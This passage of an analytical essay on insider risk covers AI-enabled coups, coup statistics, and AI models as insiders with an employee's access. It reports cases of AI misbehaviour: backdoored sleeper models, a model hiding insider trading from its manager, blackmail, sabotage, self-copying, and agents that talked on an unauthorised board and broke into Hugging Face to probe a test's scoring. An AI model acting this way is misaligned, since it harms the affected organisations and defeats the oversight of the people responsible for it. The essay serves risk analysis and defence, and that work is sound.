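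This selection effect applies only to acts that kill everyone or nearly everyone. An act that killed a million people would leave more than 99.9% of humanity to record it, so the absence of such acts is ordinary evidence. It is weak evidence, though, because very few people have ever been able to kill a million others on their own.

### Which way each mistake pushes the estimate

The table's starting figure is the number of people with access multiplied by the recorded rate of misuse, used as a forecast of acts that use a person's full reach.

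| What the calculation gets wrong | Effect | Possible size |
|---|---|---|
| The new system lacks colleagues or checks that stopped earlier attempts, or AI replaces accomplices | Estimate too low | Tenfold, if they stopped nine in ten |
| People who want to do harm seek out access | Too low | Unknown |
| Investigators missed earlier acts | Too low | Twofold, if they missed half |
| Fewer people are willing to kill more victims | Too high | 10,000-fold from 100 deaths to a million, with an exponent of 1 |
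| Some of those with access lack the skill, or their attempts fail | Too high | Tenfold, if one in ten succeeds |
| Researchers chose the profession because of a notorious case | Too high | Unknown, and largest when the count is one |
| The recorded rate comes from very few events | Wider range | 220-fold between the ends of the interval for one event |
| The rate changes from year to year | Wider range | Tenfold in Afghanistan |
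| Several curves fit the tail equally well | Wider range | Threefold just beyond the data, much more further out |
| Nobody could have recorded an extinction | Wider range, for extinction only | Depends on the disputed reasoning |

Multiplied together, the errors that lower the estimate could easily make it too low by a factor of 20 or more. People's reluctance to kill on a larger scale could outweigh all of these errors combined, but it has the least evidence behind it.

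A planner who is unsure which model is right and uses only the more plausible one could leave out most of the expected deaths. In the example with a million people, a planner might be 90% confident in chosen harm with an exponent of 1 and 10% confident in incidental harm. The average forecast would be about 101,000 deaths a year, and all but about 900 of them would come from the incidental-harm model. Better data on ordinary offenders would barely change that forecast, but evidence that cut the 10% to 1% would reduce it by about nine-tenths.

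## AI as the insider's instrument, and as an insider

Most of the insiders in the record acted alone and could do only what one person can do from a cockpit, a ward or a laboratory. Seizing a country takes thousands of soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse or warn someone. AI could remove that obstacle by doing their work for a leader who wants to abuse power. An AI system with the same access as an employee could also misuse it without a human telling it to.

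### Power without accomplices

A president who orders the army to close parliament needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out, and the order fails if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI able to do this work would let a few people seize power without persuading anyone else. They worry about heads of state and generals, and also about the leaders and staff of AI companies, who control new systems before anyone else does.

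The argument requires only that an AI system obey the wrong person, not that it seek power for itself. A head of state might openly fill the army and civil service with systems that obey him rather than the law. An engineer might secretly train a model to favour one person, and a government might then buy the model without knowing this. A company's leaders might keep for their own use a model that is far better than rival models at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

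The protection that refusal gives depends on how reluctant people are. The table shows the chance that everyone needed for a plot will go along with it, if each person decides independently.

| People the plot needs | If each has a 90% chance of agreeing | If each has a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% |

Replacing 47 of the 50 people with AI would raise the chance of full cooperation about 140-fold if each person is 90% likely to agree, but only 1.6-fold if each is 99% likely to agree. Plotters choose their inner circle for loyalty, so 99% may be realistic there, but they can't choose every soldier. People also watch one another, and many will back whichever side seems to be winning, so their decisions are not really independent.

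### Coups since 1950

Coup data are the closest thing to a record of officials turning state power against the state. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups from 14 earlier datasets, kept 450 and added seven they found themselves. Of these 457 attempts, in 94 countries, 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

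*Coups and regimes*, a working paper that uses a later version of the data, reports 491 attempts and 245 successes in more than 12,000 country-years. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* dates those successes to 1950–2024. That is about 4 attempts per 100 country-years, or one per country every 24 years. The Poisson interval is 3.7 to 4.5, which is too narrow because one coup often follows another in the same country.

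Coup attempts have become rarer. Subtracting the earlier total from the later one leaves 34 attempts between 2011 and 2024, or 2.4 a year, compared with 7.5 a year before that. The comparison is rough because the researchers also revise older entries. On 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions would follow.

It is harder to tell whether coups have become more likely to succeed. Twelve of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded, but there would be about a 12% chance of at least 12 successes even if each attempt still had a 50% chance of succeeding.

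Comparing coups with the other rates requires a guess at how many people could lead one. If each country has 1,000 such people, 12,000 country-years become 12 million person-years, and the rate is about 41 attempts per million person-years. That is nearly 70 times the middle rate for airline pilots. If each country has 100 such people, the rate would be ten times as high.

Most coup attempts are bloodless, however, so this rate measures how often officials try to take power, not how often they are willing to kill many people. An AI model that could help someone rule a country would tempt people who want power but would never release a pathogen.

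### Why the coup rate does not carry over

Coups are group acts, and the dataset includes only groups that had already formed and moved openly. The success rate of one half therefore applies to plotters who had found enough accomplices to try, though some had misjudged their support. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, for example, failed in 1962 because he could not win over enough of the military.

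Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. Among the alleged coups they rejected, 167 involved no overt attempt. If all 167 were real plots that failed, the success rate would fall from 50% to 36%. The Cline Center's coup dataset includes thwarted conspiracies, but no dataset can include the colonel who sounded out a colleague, was refused and gave up. So nobody knows how many coups refusal has prevented, and an analyst would need that number to estimate what happens when refusal disappears.

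The definition also excludes two of the most worrying possibilities. Powell and Thyne removed 52 events in which a sitting leader seized extra power, yet a sitting leader with loyal AI systems is one of the main dangers that Davidson and his colleagues describe. The dataset would also exclude a seizure of power by an AI company's executives, because they don't belong to the state apparatus.

The frequency of coups varies widely by country. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* reports 23 in Bolivia between 1950 and 1984, compared with the one or two expected at the worldwide rate. It reports none in South Africa since 1950, which is less surprising because a country with the worldwide rate would have about a 5% chance of avoiding coups for 75 years. Eleven countries account for 154 of the 491 attempts.

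Success rates also vary by country, with nine of 13 attempts succeeding in Haiti and none of 13 in Venezuela. Applying the 4% rate to the United States, where several leading AI companies are based, would probably overstate the danger today, because very different countries dominate that average. The rate could understate the danger later if AI weakened whatever has kept American officials from trying.

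### Institutions, rivals and missing capabilities

Critics can point to this variation as evidence that institutions work. Some countries have been protected for generations, and democracy can't be the only reason, because Mexico had no coups during its authoritarian period from 1917 to 2000. The reply is that institutions act through people. A court can declare an order illegal, but somebody has to enforce the ruling, and a leader whose police force consisted of obedient machines could ignore it. This reply becomes stronger as AI takes over more of the work of judges, police officers and soldiers. While most of them are human, a would-be dictator with excellent AI still has to win them over or defeat them.

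Rival AI systems might also protect a country. If several companies have models of similar ability, the plotters' opponents could use one to detect hacking or plan a defence. But a company's staff can use a model before outsiders do, and developers now hold back some of their most dangerous models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A rival model that arrives three months later helps only if the takeover is still under way. The defenders also need permission to use it, and its owner may refuse if it sympathises with the plotters or prefers to stay neutral.

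The argument's weakest point, for now, is AI's capability. Today's models write software and analyse documents, but they can't occupy a television station. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) notes that AI systems still have limited ability to act on physical objects, though robots and drones are quickly narrowing the gap.

AI is nevertheless spreading through the institutions that a coup would need. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, an American military AI service, has reached more than 1.3 million users. Models also run on classified networks and reportedly help to identify targets in live operations. This shows that the armed forces use AI widely, but not that they have handed over command. Users who ask a model to summarise a report can still refuse an illegal order.

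A comment on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and could not easily use humans to control it. A *misaligned* system, one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended, could then take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but an overconfident one might go ahead and make the outcome worse for everybody, including himself.

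### What one developer's rules say about its own staff

Anthropic has tried to build refusal into its model, Claude. Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, tells it not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If this works, Claude will also refuse when an executive uses it to replace reluctant employees.

The people best placed to abuse a model may also be able to retrain it or change its instructions. Someone at xAI bypassed the usual code review to change Grok's prompt. Secret changes may also be hard to find. Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers trained models to behave maliciously from a certain date, and some of the deception survived later training meant to remove it. The experiments don't show that such behaviour arises by itself, but a disloyal engineer would plant it deliberately, as the researchers did.

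Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, has treated staff largely as possible thieves of model weights. The May 2025 version did not require its ASL-3 security standard to stop sophisticated insiders. That standard covers models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The roadmap that accompanied the policy's February 2026 rewrite goes further by setting a goal of keeping central records of AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Such records could expose an engineer who acts alone, but they would do less against senior executives who can decide what the company records and who reads it.

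### AI systems with an employee's access

Martin, a personnel security specialist, and Mercer, an AI researcher, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They suggest replacing "person" with "entity" so that the definition covers AI. They compare human and AI insiders on five main characteristics and propose three more: vulnerability, physicality and accountability. The table compares their account of AI systems with what is known about people.

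| Characteristic | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Some plan the harm, as Rodney Wilkinson did at Koeberg, and others cause it unwittingly | Could come from the design or the instructions, or emerge without either |
| External influence | The Taliban persuaded or threatened some Afghan soldiers | Outsiders can manipulate or direct the system |
| Covertness | Harold Shipman killed for 27 years | May work too fast or too strangely for people to follow |
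| Timing | Most known insiders turn after joining | Before deployment, or later through new data, altered instructions or interference |
| Access | Tends to grow as staff change jobs | Often wide from the start, because the work involves large amounts of data |
| Vulnerability | Debt, flattery and threats | Manipulation through mechanisms that researchers understand poorly |
| Physicality | Can act on objects directly | Mostly acts through control systems, robots or drones |
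| Accountability | Employers and courts can punish them | Nobody has settled who should answer for the harm |

A security team could use this as a checklist, but not to estimate a rate. Martin and Mercer have few examples, and several come from experiments. In one, a model received an inside tip about a share, traded on it and hid the reason from its manager. They caution that such behaviour can be explained without an intention to deceive in the human sense.

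In a June 2026 memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues argue that governments should already treat misaligned models as an insider risk. Most of the group work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Their reasons are that agencies are giving models authorised access to sensitive information and networks, and that models have taken harmful actions in research settings that their operators did not want. These include blackmail, sabotage, attempts to copy themselves elsewhere, and secretly obtaining tools that were off limits.

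Most American insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not apply to software. The memorandum recommends testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and adding controls to limit the damage if testing and monitoring fail. Apollo would presumably welcome more demand for testing, but the gap in the rules is real.

The memorandum goes too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. It acknowledges that behaviour in an adversarial test may not recur after deployment. It also uses a definition that includes unwitting harm, so a model that leaked a document by mistake would count. The rates for pilots, nurses and scientists exclude mistakes, so a rate for AI that included them would look alarming by comparison even if no model had ever deliberately misused its access.

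### Where the comparison with people holds

The comparison works best for controls that don't depend on the insider's motive. Limiting access, keeping logs and requiring a second approval can stop a harmful action whether it comes from a resentful clerk or a badly trained model. Martin and Mercer also warn of *privilege creep*, in which people keep old access rights as they gain new ones. A model could acquire extra access in the same way, or by persuading a manager that it needs the access to finish its work.

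Screening and deterrence transfer less well to AI models. A new model has no employment history or criminal record. Martin and Mercer suggest that a *model card*, a document describing a model and its test results, could serve as a kind of CV, though the model's developer writes it. An employer also cannot threaten a model with prison or the loss of a pension. Martin and Mercer instead propose deterring outsiders who might try to manipulate the model.

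An AI model can be tested for misuse far more often than a person can. An airline can't put a pilot alone in a cockpit 30,000 times to see whether he deliberately crashes, but a developer can run a model through 30,000 trials. If none of them produces misuse, the rule of three puts the rate below 1 in 10,000 per task, with 95% confidence. Even so, a system that handled a million tasks a day could have up to 100 incidents daily. The limit applies to real work only if the trials resemble that work and the model behaves the same way in both, which it may not do if it can recognise a test.

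### A thousand people and a thousand copies

A more basic reason human rates of misuse don't transfer to AI is that copies of one model share the same training. If one copy would misuse its access in some situation, the others probably would too, whereas one pilot's decision to crash is almost no evidence of what the pilot of the next aircraft will do that day.

Suppose an organisation employs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing their access this year. Another organisation uses 1,000 copies of one model. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a fault that makes every copy misuse its access, and otherwise none will. On average, each organisation would have one offender.

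Identical behaviour is an extreme assumption, because copies work on different tasks and receive different information. The last column therefore shows a milder fault, which has a 1% chance of being present and, if present, gives each copy a 10% chance of offending.

| | 1,000 independent people | 1,000 copies that all act alike | 1,000 copies with a milder shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of offenders | 1 | 1 | 1 |
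| Chance of at least one | 63% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more | 1 in 9 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| Usual number when there are any | One or two | 1,000 | About 100 |

The first organisation will probably have an incident this year, but almost certainly a small one. The second will probably have none, with a small chance of disaster. If one offender can do only limited damage but ten acting together could destroy the organisation, identical copies are about 9,000 times as dangerous as the people, although the expected number of offenders is the same. Ten human offenders would also have to find and trust one another. Copies with the same fault would act together without anyone having to recruit them, so here too the organisation would lose the protection that refusal gives against a human plot.

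People don't act entirely independently of one another either. Insider attacks in Afghanistan came in clusters, but even there only a tiny share of soldiers and police took part.

Copies of a model share dispositions, so a clean record also proves less about them than it does about people. If a thousand people work for a year without an incident, they provide 1,000 person-years of exposure, and the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at 3 per 1,000 person-years. A thousand copies that all act alike provide only one trial of whether the model has the fault. Running them for longer helps if they meet new situations, but it reveals little about the next model. If developers had deployed 50 independently trained models without a mass event, the upper limit would be 3/50, or 6% per model. Successive models from one company share data and methods, so 50 of them would count as fewer than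 50 independent trials.

The rule that two people must approve a dangerous action offers less protection if copies of the same model give both approvals, because both may share the flaw that made the action look acceptable. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another. This should help, though models trained on much of the same text may still make some of the same mistakes.

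A developer that finds a dangerous fault in one copy of an AI model can withdraw or retrain every copy, whereas an airline that investigates a deliberate crash learns very little about its other pilots.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI *agents* (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

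If the agents had decided independently, each would have needed roughly a 58% chance of joining to produce about 700 participants, and a similar group in the same situation would attack almost every time. The more natural explanation is that their behaviour was linked, either because training had given them similar dispositions or because the idea spread through their messages. Better isolation would help with the messages but not with a disposition that every agent already had. About 500 agents didn't join, which shows that similar systems can act differently, so the milder fault in the table is a closer match than perfectly identical behaviour.

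METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked. If so, it resembles incidental harm more than chosen harm, because the damage to Hugging Face was a by-product of another goal. The agents had permission to work inside the test but not to enter Hugging Face, so they were outsiders to the company they attacked. The case is good evidence that large numbers of AI agents can misbehave together, but it shouldn't be counted as a case of AI systems misusing legitimate access.

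The attack should also count as one event, not 700, just as Shipman counts as one offender, so it is very weak evidence about how often other groups of agents would do the same.
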